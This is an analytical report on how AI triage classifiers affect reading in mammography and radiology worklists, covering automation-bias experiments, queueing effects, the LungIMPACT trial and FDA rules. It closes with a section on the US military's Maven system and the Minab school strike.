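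The team is adding scores to the control group's exams, which could settle part of this. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the analysis will test for fewer false positives at low scores and fewer missed cancers at high ones. It does not seem to be out yet, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists only three analyses from the trial, on early safety, on detection and workload, and on interval cancers. For a triage rule, it would be at least as useful to know whether radiologists overlooked more cancers at low scores. The team would need interval cancers by score in both groups for that, and there may be too few of them for a clear answer.

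### Experiments with wrong advice

In routine screening, exams that show a visible cancer but get a low score are too rare to study easily, so researchers run experiments in which they know, or decide, when the advice is wrong.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

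| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the danger to patients, because a rating can be off by one category without changing the woman's care. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good classifier's would be.

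Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment on brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 cases twice, once with AI and once without. In cases where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each level had only three readers, so the differences may reflect the individuals as much as their experience. The errors were also false alarms, which a later check can correct.

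The effect a study finds also depends on which outcome it records. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiologists in training chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but they had picked the right category, they changed the plan to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The opposite error, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%. An experiment that recorded only the category would have missed most of this effect, so for a screening programme the outcome to record is the decision to recall.

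An eye-tracking study from July 2026 comes closest to the case where a classifier wrongly gives an exam a low score. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. Their eyes also fixed on fewer places and rested there for less time. This suggests that they searched less and did not merely dismiss lesions they had seen. If so, telling radiologists to question the AI's advice may not help much, because they can't reconsider a lesion they never looked at.

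Even a strong effect of low scores on readers would have caused few missed cancers in MASAI, because the classifier left so few cancers in the low-scored group. Single readers found 6 cancers among 30,464 exams that scored 1 to 7. If the low scores had reduced their sensitivity in the same proportion as in the eye-tracking study, they would have found about 11 without seeing the scores. The loss would be about 5 cancers, or one per 6,000 exams. The same inattention would lead readers to miss considerably more cancers if the threshold were higher or the scores had drifted downwards.

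### When readers distrust the machine

Radiologists don't always defer to a classifier. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how second readers treat first opinions from a machine and from a colleague. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, read all the mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from a commercial classifier in about half of the cases and from one of five radiologists in the rest. Every first opinion appeared as the same kind of box on the image, and the second readers were told its source only half of the time.

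The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the human first readers' average, which makes the second reader's effect easy to see.

| | Classifier first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first opinion | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity after the second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the first opinion | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity after the second reader | 79.5% | 83.6% |

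Second readers mainly removed false alarms when the first opinion came from a classifier, and mainly found additional cancers when it came from a colleague. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a classifier's opinion as after a colleague's opinion that was equally right or wrong (odds ratio 2.14, confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers correcting the classifier's false alarms. Second readers also corrected a larger share of first-reader errors when they knew whose opinion it was (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they did not).

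The extra scrutiny also led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags from the classifier. Something similar may have happened in the Stockholm hospital study, where few of the women whom only the classifier had flagged were recalled after the consensus meetings. The second readers removed 63% of the classifier's mistaken boxes around large benign calcifications but only 21% of those around benign masses.

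These results seem to contradict the experiments on automation bias, but the readers had different experiences with AI. Readers in the 2023 experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. The readers here had read a one-page summary of the classifier's accuracy and typical failures, and then saw many boxes that marked nothing significant. How far radiologists trust a classifier probably depends on which errors they have seen it make. They can see that a box around healthy tissue is wrong, but no box draws their attention to a cancer the classifier missed. In a triage system, they may therefore become sceptical of high scores but keep trusting low ones, even though they would need to question low scores to catch missed cancers.

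The experiment used only four second readers, and its classifier raised far more false alarms than would be acceptable in a screening programme. At a normal cancer prevalence, the procedure with the classifier would have recalled 208 women per 1,000, compared with 168 for the procedure with two radiologists. Both rates are several times higher than in any programme described here, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

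### Hiding scores, delaying marks or alerting afterwards

Designers can reduce automation bias by changing what radiologists see and when they see it.

| What the radiologist sees | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No score or mark while reading | Following the classifier in either direction | No help in finding cancers; the routing itself may give the score away |
| The score at once, marks after a first look (MASAI) | Looking only where the marks are | A low score can still discourage a careful search |
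| An alert after an "unsuspicious" verdict (PRAIM) | A biased first look at highly scored exams | No help with cancers that score low; readers may come to rely on the alert |
| A "normal" tag before reading (PRAIM) | Possibly some needless recalls | A less careful search of exams with the tag |

No trial has compared these arrangements directly, so the choice among them rests on indirect evidence. Eisemann and colleagues argue that PRAIM's late alert limits automation bias, but they also say that its "normal" tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. The alert has stronger support because it plausibly accounts for most of the additional cancers found. Reading the 2,233 exams with an alert also took only about 60 hours, at a median of 99 seconds each, in a group of 260,739 women. The benefit of the tag is less certain because nobody measured how long the same exams take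 without it.

The two features used in PRAIM could be separated. A programme could keep the alert and hide the tag, so that radiologists read every exam without knowing its score and get an alert only if they read a high-scoring exam as normal. They would then lose any time the tag might save on normal-tagged exams. Over the years, they might also come to rely on the alert and search less thoroughly. PRAIM recorded the first months of use, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that behaviour may change as radiologists get used to the software.

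The score is hard to hide when it also determines who reads the exam. If low-scored exams arrive in a separate list, or are the only ones without a second reader, a radiologist can work out the score. Sorting can affect reading even if nobody thinks about scores. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that triage changes how common cancer is in a reading list, which may unconsciously shift how much suspicion a radiologist needs before flagging an exam. Mixing low-scored and high-scored exams in a single unlabelled list would help with both problems, as long as the list doesn't reveal which exams will have a second reader.

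Some remedies leave the output visible and try to change how people use it. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Readers did better when they were told the first reader's identity, which gives some support to the idea that it helps to know more about the source of a reading. Showing probabilities seems less promising for low-scored exams, because an accurate figure might be one in 5,000, and a radiologist who sees that number on every such exam has little reason to slow down.

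A programme could test the effect of a visible tag by hiding it on a random half of its low-scored exams. The same radiologists would read both halves in the same weeks, which would avoid the self-selection that complicated PRAIM. The number of cancers found would still be a poor measure, because the programme would need about 260,000 low-scored exams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as PRAIM's, from 2.3 to 1.3 per 10,000 exams. Reading times and recalls would show a difference much sooner, but a shorter reading is not necessarily a worse one. To check whether it is worse, the programme could add archived low-scored exams with known cancers to the radiologists' worklist and count how many of those cancers they find with and without the tag.

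## Changing the order in which exams are read

Many hospitals use a triage classifier only to reorder the worklist, so that radiologists reach urgent exams sooner, such as a brain scan showing bleeding that gets worse by the hour.

### Why a missed case can wait longer

Without a classifier, many departments read exams in order of arrival. With one, radiologists read flagged exams first, in order of arrival. An unflagged exam waits for whatever was already in the queue and for every flagged exam that arrives before a radiologist gets to it. A patient whose disease the classifier misses is in this slower group.

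*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect on waiting times with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In its simplest example, one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per exam, and 10% of exams show the disease. The classifier flags 95% of the exams with the disease and 11% of the others, and the radiologist interrupts an unflagged exam whenever a flagged one arrives. The average waits in this table follow from those assumptions and the standard formulas for such queues.

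| Share of the radiologist's time needed for reading | First in, first out | Flagged exams | Unflagged exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 2 minutes | 235 minutes |

The quiet clinic has hardly any queue to reorder. At 80%, exams with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average, including those the classifier misses. Thompson and colleagues also give this figure, but elsewhere they put the saving at about an hour, which can't be right if the average wait was only 40 minutes to begin with.

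The average wait over all exams doesn't change, because the radiologist does the same work in a different order. Flagged exams are read sooner, and the total time they save is added to the waits of the others. At 80%, a missed case waits 49 minutes instead of 40, which is a modest increase.

The time saved also depends on the classifier's threshold. A classifier that flags every exam or none leaves the reading order unchanged. The saving is largest at a threshold in between, where the classifier catches most of the disease without filling the fast queue with false alarms.

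### A million simulated chest X-rays

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined both average waits and the longest waits, which averages don't show. They took arrival and reporting times from 1,408 exams at a university hospital in Hamburg, where the average turnaround time was 80 minutes, and labelled another 600 X-rays to estimate how common eight findings were. Their computer model then simulated about 1,000,000 chest X-rays over 11,000 days, with a virtual radiologist reporting them at the real department's pace.

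Two radiologists had ranked the eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. The classifier's output determined each X-ray's place in the queue. The table gives turnaround times in minutes.

| Reading order | Collapsed lung, mean | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, mean | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
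| Classifier with 5% false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Classifier with 5% misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Classifier with 5% false alarms and a maximum waiting time | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the classifier detected 82% of the collapsed lungs. The mean turnaround for X-rays showing a collapsed lung fell by more than half, but the longest rose by almost five hours because some of the X-rays the classifier missed went to the back of the queue. Normal X-rays took 34 minutes longer on average, which is the intended tradeoff.

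Baltruschat and colleagues tried to reduce missed cases by adjusting the thresholds so that the classifier missed only 5% of each finding, but the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung rose to 1,293 minutes. There are two likely reasons. The simulation contained roughly 38,000 collapsed lungs, so a 5% miss rate still left about 1,900 of them unflagged, and a long wait for any one of these could set the maximum. The new thresholds also raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% for collapsed lungs and to 72% for masses, so a missed X-ray had more flagged ones ahead of it.

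The longest wait was for a single X-ray in a million, and the typical missed case took much less time. If the collapsed lungs that the classifier caught took about 30 minutes, as they did with a perfect classifier, the 18% it missed must have averaged about an hour for the overall mean to be 35.6 minutes. That is still faster than first in, first out, probably because many of these X-rays also showed a second finding that the classifier did flag. Software that looks for only one condition wouldn't offer this protection.

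A maximum waiting time worked better than a lower miss rate. Any X-ray that has waited past a set limit moves to the front of the queue, regardless of how the classifier labelled it. The longest turnaround for a collapsed lung fell from 1,178 to 979 minutes, while the mean rose by only 3 minutes. That longest turnaround is still 89 minutes above first in, first out. For the other findings, the longest turnaround was about 1,280 to 1,360 minutes, compared with 900 to 930 without a classifier. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the limit "solves this problem".

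The waiting-time limit can't be very short, because if most X-rays reach it, they all get top priority and the queue returns to order of arrival. The rule also works only if somebody has time to read the X-rays that come due. The virtual radiologist cleared the whole worklist once a day, but an organisation that never clears its queue would soon have mostly overdue items at the front.

### What hospitals have measured

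Most hospital studies compare periods before and after the software was introduced, and most measure time to a report. The first row of this table is from Batra's 2023 study, as summarised by Diagnostic Imaging. The next two are from a 2025 study by FDA and University of Chicago researchers, described in Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites the fourth result. The last is from Petry's study, listed in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*.

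| Condition | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | Turnaround time of scans with a clot | 59.9 minutes | 47.6 minutes |
| Blood clots in the lungs, working hours | Turnaround time | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes |
| Blood clots in the lungs, other hours | Turnaround time | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes (not significant) |
| Brain haemorrhage, emergency patients | Turnaround time | 75 minutes | 69 minutes |
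| Brain haemorrhage | Stay in hospital | 10.9 days | 9.6 days |

The Chicago results fit the queueing model, with a clear gain when radiologists were busy and almost none when they weren't. Batra's study gives the best evidence that the new order caused the gain. The time before a radiologist opened a scan fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while the time spent reading it stayed at about 26 minutes. However, the comparison left out 223 scans that a transfer fault kept from the software, so the results apply only to scans the software received.

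The shorter hospital stay is the outcome closest to what patients care about, but it is also the hardest to attribute to the software. Reordering exams saves minutes, and it isn't clear how that would shorten a stay by 1.3 days. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods may explain much of the difference.

Some studies instead compare flagged with unflagged exams during the same period, which makes reordering look better than it is. O'Neill's 2021 study of brain haemorrhage, quoted by the software's manufacturer, Aidoc, found that the wait was 12.0 minutes for flagged scans and 15.5 for unflagged ones. Reordering pushes unflagged scans back, so part of the gap may come from reading them later rather than from reading flagged scans sooner.

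The problem is more serious in *Advanced machine learning in action*, a 2017 study in which a classifier upgraded 94 of 347 routine head scans to urgent. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the rest after a median of 512. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* presents this as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes, but the two figures describe different patients. The classifier's sensitivity was 70%, so about 26 scans with a haemorrhage presumably stayed in the slow queue. Those scans would have been in that queue without the classifier too, but with it, 94 other scans moved ahead of them.

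Waits also depend on how a department uses the flags. O'Neill's hospital first showed them in a pop-up window, then marked them in the worklist, and finally used them to reorder the worklist. Only reordering shortened waits. Momin's systematic review in *European Radiology* of 38 studies, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found that software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notifications. The average time saved was 4.3 minutes for brain haemorrhage, 12.3 for lung clots, 20.5 for stroke and 29.7 for chest diseases. The summary lists how to handle missed cases as an open question.

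Patients who already have priority gain least from reordering. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged brain scans sooner for outpatients and inpatients, but the improvement for emergency patients was not statistically significant. The largest gain was for lung clots that nobody was looking for on scans of cancer patients, where turnaround fell from several days to about an hour and a half, according to *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*. A classifier helps most when the existing queue is long and nothing in the doctor's order suggests urgency.

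*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and, after a break of at least four weeks, reread them in order of urgency. Mean turnaround time fell from 876 to 82 minutes. Reordering can't explain most of that drop, because even the reports on X-rays classified as normal, which came last in the new order, were ready about 90% sooner.

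In the second round, the radiologists also had a tool that drafted the reports, which cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. But faster reporting doesn't explain the whole change in turnaround either. Each radiologist had about 130 X-rays on average, which would take less than five hours at 2 minutes each, so a mean turnaround of more than 14 hours probably includes long periods when they were doing something else. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of the reporting session, not from the time of the X-ray, so their figures aren't comparable with those of other studies.

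The effect of reordering is easier to see within the second round, when the median was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones. In the first round, the categories didn't differ significantly. But there were only 28 critical X-rays, and the study didn't measure what happened to the patients. It also didn't measure accuracy, which would have been worth measuring given the median of 12 seconds for each normal X-ray.

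### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnoses

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of reordering. The trial analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024, all requested by general practitioners. It followed patients beyond the X-ray report, and its main questions were whether prioritisation led to an earlier CT scan, the usual next test after a suspicious X-ray, and to an earlier diagnosis of lung cancer.

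The researchers randomly switched prioritisation on or off for whole weekdays at each site. The classifier, qXR, analysed every X-ray whether prioritisation was on or off, and the people writing the reports could always see its marks. When prioritisation was on, the worklist also alerted them to X-rays that the classifier had flagged as abnormal, so that they could report these immediately. The trial therefore measures only the effect of the order, and can't show whether having the classifier is better than not having it.

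| Median time from the X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
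| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, a kind of average that is less affected by a few very long waits, so they don't exactly match the medians. The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans that had nothing to do with the X-ray, so Woznitza and colleagues also looked at scans within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

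Prioritisation brought reports about 13 hours sooner, but it did not clearly speed up any later step. The researchers consider it conclusive that prioritisation had no impact on time to CT or diagnosis. The trial rules out a large benefit, but a small one would be hard to detect. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the confidence interval runs from a diagnosis about 8 days earlier to one about 7 days later. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 days. If all 13 hours had carried through to diagnosis, the 46-day wait would have been about half a day shorter.

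Prioritisation may have slightly increased the share of patients who had a CT scan within 14 days, which was 3.4% (1,452 of 42,833) with it and 3.0% (1,314 of 44,112) without it. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the trial had randomised individual patients, but it randomised days, and the two groups had a slightly different mix of hospitals. The number of scans within the first 72 hours was almost the same, at 241 and 236.

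The 13 hours may overstate what reordering achieved. X-rays waited about two days for a report, so those from "off" days were often still in the queue when flagged X-rays from an "on" day arrived. If the flagged X-rays overtook them, prioritisation lengthened waits in the comparison group as well as shortening waits for flagged X-rays. Any test that switches a queue between two rules day by day can have this problem unless the queue empties before each switch.

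### Where the classifier and the radiologists disagreed

LungIMPACT also included an unusually large review of disagreements between the classifier and the report, which differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers, who are trained to write reports, checked 26,505 of these. Their recommendations add up to 4,994 actionable cases, or 18.8% of those they checked. The trial's abstract gives a higher figure of 6,750, or 23.9% of all the disagreements, because it includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

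Most of the actionable cases were minor, and 3,077 needed only follow-up by a general practitioner. The reviewers suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 cancers were later diagnosed in this group. The radiologist didn't necessarily miss all of these cancers, since the AI and the radiologist could have disagreed about another finding on the same X-ray.

A separate comparison of the 558 patients with lung cancer is more useful for judging misses. "Abnormal" here means that the classifier detected or the report listed any finding.

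| Classifier | Radiologist's report | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The classifier labelled 55 of the 558 X-rays (about 10%) as normal. These would have stayed in the slower queue, although the reports for 22 of them noted an abnormality. The median for those 22 was 50 days, not much longer than the 38 days when the classifier and the report agreed, and the difference could be due to chance.

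For the 53 patients whose X-rays only the classifier considered abnormal, the person writing the report could already see the classifier's marks. These patients' cancers took more than twice as long to diagnose as those in patients whose X-rays both the classifier and the report considered abnormal. Some of the cancers may have been too faint to recognise on an X-ray, and the classifier may have flagged something unrelated. But a closer look at these cases might help patients more than reading X-rays sooner.

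The classifier also raised many false alarms. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, reviewers judged 11,284 of its marks for opacities (cloudy areas in the lung) wrong and 7,931 right. The people who wrote the reports said they could dismiss most false findings quickly. In a prioritised worklist, though, each false alarm can delay another patient's report.

### When the next step is slow

The X-ray report is an early step in diagnosing lung cancer. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza says in a statement by University College London Hospitals, which led the trial (UCLH, 2026). The statement lists telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic and the meeting of specialists. England's national standard calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day CT scan.

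Whether the 13 hours saved shorten a patient's total wait depends on the kind of delay that follows. If the patient next needs a scanner that runs at full capacity and always has a backlog, faster reports for everyone don't increase the number of scans. Patients join the scanner's queue sooner and wait there longer. A flag can still help some of them if it also moves them up that queue, but others then wait longer.

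If the next step is a weekly meeting, a report that arrives 13 hours earlier makes no difference to most patients. About one in 13 would make an earlier meeting and gain a week. The average gain is still 13 hours, but the median may not change.

When a team is ready to act, an earlier alert can bring treatment forward by almost as much time. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study of strokes caused by a blocked artery, in which software alerts reached the treatment team 22 minutes sooner and doctors began the procedure to remove the clot 23 minutes sooner. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that for every 15 minutes saved before such treatment, 3.9% of patients have less disability afterward. If that relationship is roughly linear, saving 23 minutes would help about 6% of patients.

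Changing the later steps can also help lung cancer patients. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) tested a procedure without AI, in which a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the trial included only 49 cancers. The procedure removed the waits for both the report and the scan, whereas LungIMPACT shortened only the wait for the report, and only by about a quarter.

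Before buying a classifier to reorder a queue, an organisation should therefore measure how long each later step takes. If reading accounts for two days out of 46, even instant reading would save only two days. LungIMPACT advises against worklist prioritisation in this setting and suggests that any flag should lead to immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of follow-up tests.

### US rules for software that flags urgent scans

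In 2017, Viz.ai applied to the FDA to market ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to possible strokes. The FDA then created a category for triage software, which must leave every exam in the queue.

Under the eCFR, such software also may not mark or highlight a location in the original image. The FDA's product definition adds that the software may provide no information from its analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist learns that the software flagged the scan but not where or why. These limits largely separate the software's effect on when a scan is read from its effect on how it is read, although the flag alone may still influence the reader. qXR as used in LungIMPACT wouldn't fit this category because it marked its findings on the images.

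Before selling the software, a manufacturer must demonstrate "effective triage" in tests planned in advance. The regulation's example of effective triage is faster review of the prioritised images. The tests must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. The labelling must report these results and describe the situations in which the software may fail.

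FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists two risks of reordering. A missed case may lead to delayed or incorrect care, and alerts for some patients may delay the reading of other patients' images. The FDA addresses both risks through testing and labelling. The regulation doesn't require proof that patients are treated sooner or have better outcomes, so a manufacturer could meet the example standard with a gain like LungIMPACT's 13 hours. It also sets no maximum waiting time for unflagged exams, so each hospital decides how long a missed case may wait.

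## How classifiers sort military sensor data today

The US military has used classifiers on drone video and satellite images since 2017. Its officials have published much less about these classifiers than medical researchers have about theirs. The officials describe what the software detects and how much faster the work has become, but say little about the images that analysts no longer look at.

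### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as a small "pathfinder" programme for Air Force special operations, according to Defense One (2025). The name now covers two related systems. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over in January 2023. The Maven Smart System is a platform built by the data-analytics company Palantir. Military personnel use it to plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

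The models process the data first. NGA's director told The Cipher Brief that the agency sends all the data it collects through them. The models produce detections, which label objects such as vehicles or ships and give their positions in an image or video. Other software then displays the detections or uses them to alert an analyst. MeriTalk reports that Maven has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, who work with it through more than 35 software tools.

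Some models also compare images of the same place over time, which helps analysts infer what is happening there. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes such models as central to the Maven Smart System.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. One program is easier to use than ten that don't share data. But if analysts used to see the same sensor data through several systems with different filters, moving to a single platform could remove an unplanned second check.

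### Which routing rule Maven resembles

Maven does several jobs, and each resembles a different medical arrangement.

| What the software does | Closest medical arrangement | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labels objects in images and video | Marks on an image that a person views anyway | Whether anyone views the images without labels |
| Alerts analysts to unusual activity | A changed reading order | How long the other images wait, and whether anyone reaches them |
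| Counts objects at many sites | No reader, if analysts use the counts without opening the images | How often a person checks a count |
| Suggests targets | A shortlist from which people choose | How the system ranks targets and what it leaves out |

NGA's account includes no rule like the Swedish one, under which every exam gets at least one reader and the score determines whether it gets a second. The account also omits what happens to an image in which the models detect nothing.

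Whether a classifier works as a reading aid or a filter probably depends on the analyst's task. An analyst who watches one naval base may open every new image, so the labels only help with reading them. An analyst who searches a whole coastline for a missile launcher can't open every image and will probably start with the detections. NGA's plans include both kinds of work, which it describes as monitoring known behaviour at known locations and searching for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. The same model, with the same threshold, can therefore help analysts read images in one office and, in another, filter out images that no one has read.

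Automated counting comes closest to leaving images unexamined by a person. Maxar (2025), a satellite-imagery company, announced a contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for NGA at many locations at once. The agency uses the results to count objects and identify trends and anomalies. If a model misses four of twelve aircraft at an airfield, the analyst receives a count of eight, which looks ordinary. A steady error may not distort the trend much, because the count would still rise when more aircraft arrived, but an error that varies with the weather or season could create a false trend.

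Software may also influence which images are taken. NGA wants a service that continuously presents options to the people who decide where to point satellites, based on standing needs, the satellites' constraints and current events. If the service rarely proposed a certain region, analysts would have few images of it to review. The medical counterpart would be software that helped decide which women to invite for screening.

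NGA wants to turn more of the observations that analysts record into training labels for the models, and it has prepared a data-labelling effort worth more than $700 million. When analysts choose their own images, they can label objects that a model has been missing. If they open only the images that the model flagged, their labels can correct its false alarms but will include few of its misses, a circularity also found in archives of mammograms.

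### What the published figures measure

Most of the figures NGA's leaders have given in public are about speed and volume. In the Cipher Brief interview, the director said the best measure of the agency's year was how fast the models process data. Latency, the delay before a detection is available, had improved by 80% in one year. If that means 80% less delay, a detection that used to take ten minutes now takes two. As with chest X-rays in England, the gain matters only if the next person in the chain is ready to act on the detection.

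Analysts also sorted through 40% more sensor imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. That is a large gain, but its importance depends on how much imagery they were leaving unsorted before. If they had been sorting a tenth of it, they would now sort 14%. The amount of data is also growing, and NGA considers it possible that it will triple within five to ten years. That would mean growth of 12% to 25% a year, so a single 40% increase would keep up for about one and a half to three years.

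In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise. According to Breaking Defense (2025), he added that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, less than the median of 99 seconds that German radiologists took to read an exam with an alert. People working at that pace would have little time to look for anything the software had not shown them.

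NGA says Maven has helped with objectives that include improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance." The agency gives no accuracy figure and doesn't make clear whether the models have reached that level. It also doesn't say which people the models were compared with, how long those people had for each image, or what they were looking for. In mammography, a classifier's measured sensitivity varied greatly with similar details, such as which cancers were counted and which manufacturer's machine took the images.

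Published detection rates also need careful reading, because a rate per object differs from a rate per image. If a model detects 90% of vehicles, it has a 10% chance of detecting nothing in an image with one vehicle. If its errors were independent, that chance would fall to 0.1% for an image with three vehicles. A filter built on this model would then rarely discard an image of a convoy but would discard one in ten images of a lone launcher. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, since the same snow, darkness or camouflage can hide every vehicle in a scene. The most useful figure for a triage classifier is therefore the share of important images in which it detects nothing, broken down by conditions and type of object.

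NGA has begun to check models more formally through its Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models scheme, the agency's first attempt at common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security across the intelligence agencies and the military. The scheme includes a standard model card, a document that describes a model and its performance. MeriTalk reported that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to submit models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker. The accuracy a model needs to pass does not appear to be public.

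Accreditation could prevent some of the problems that hospitals had with new machines and software versions, if NGA repeats it after each change. But it assesses a model, and the same model can be used with very different routing rules. A detection rate that is acceptable for marking images an analyst will study anyway may be far too low for deciding which images nobody opens.

### The strike on a school in Minab

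On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Maven Smart System, which then included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

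The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

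An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems didn't exchange the relevant data, according to a later Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

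Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, for the strike. According to The Decoder, AI is supposed to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings.

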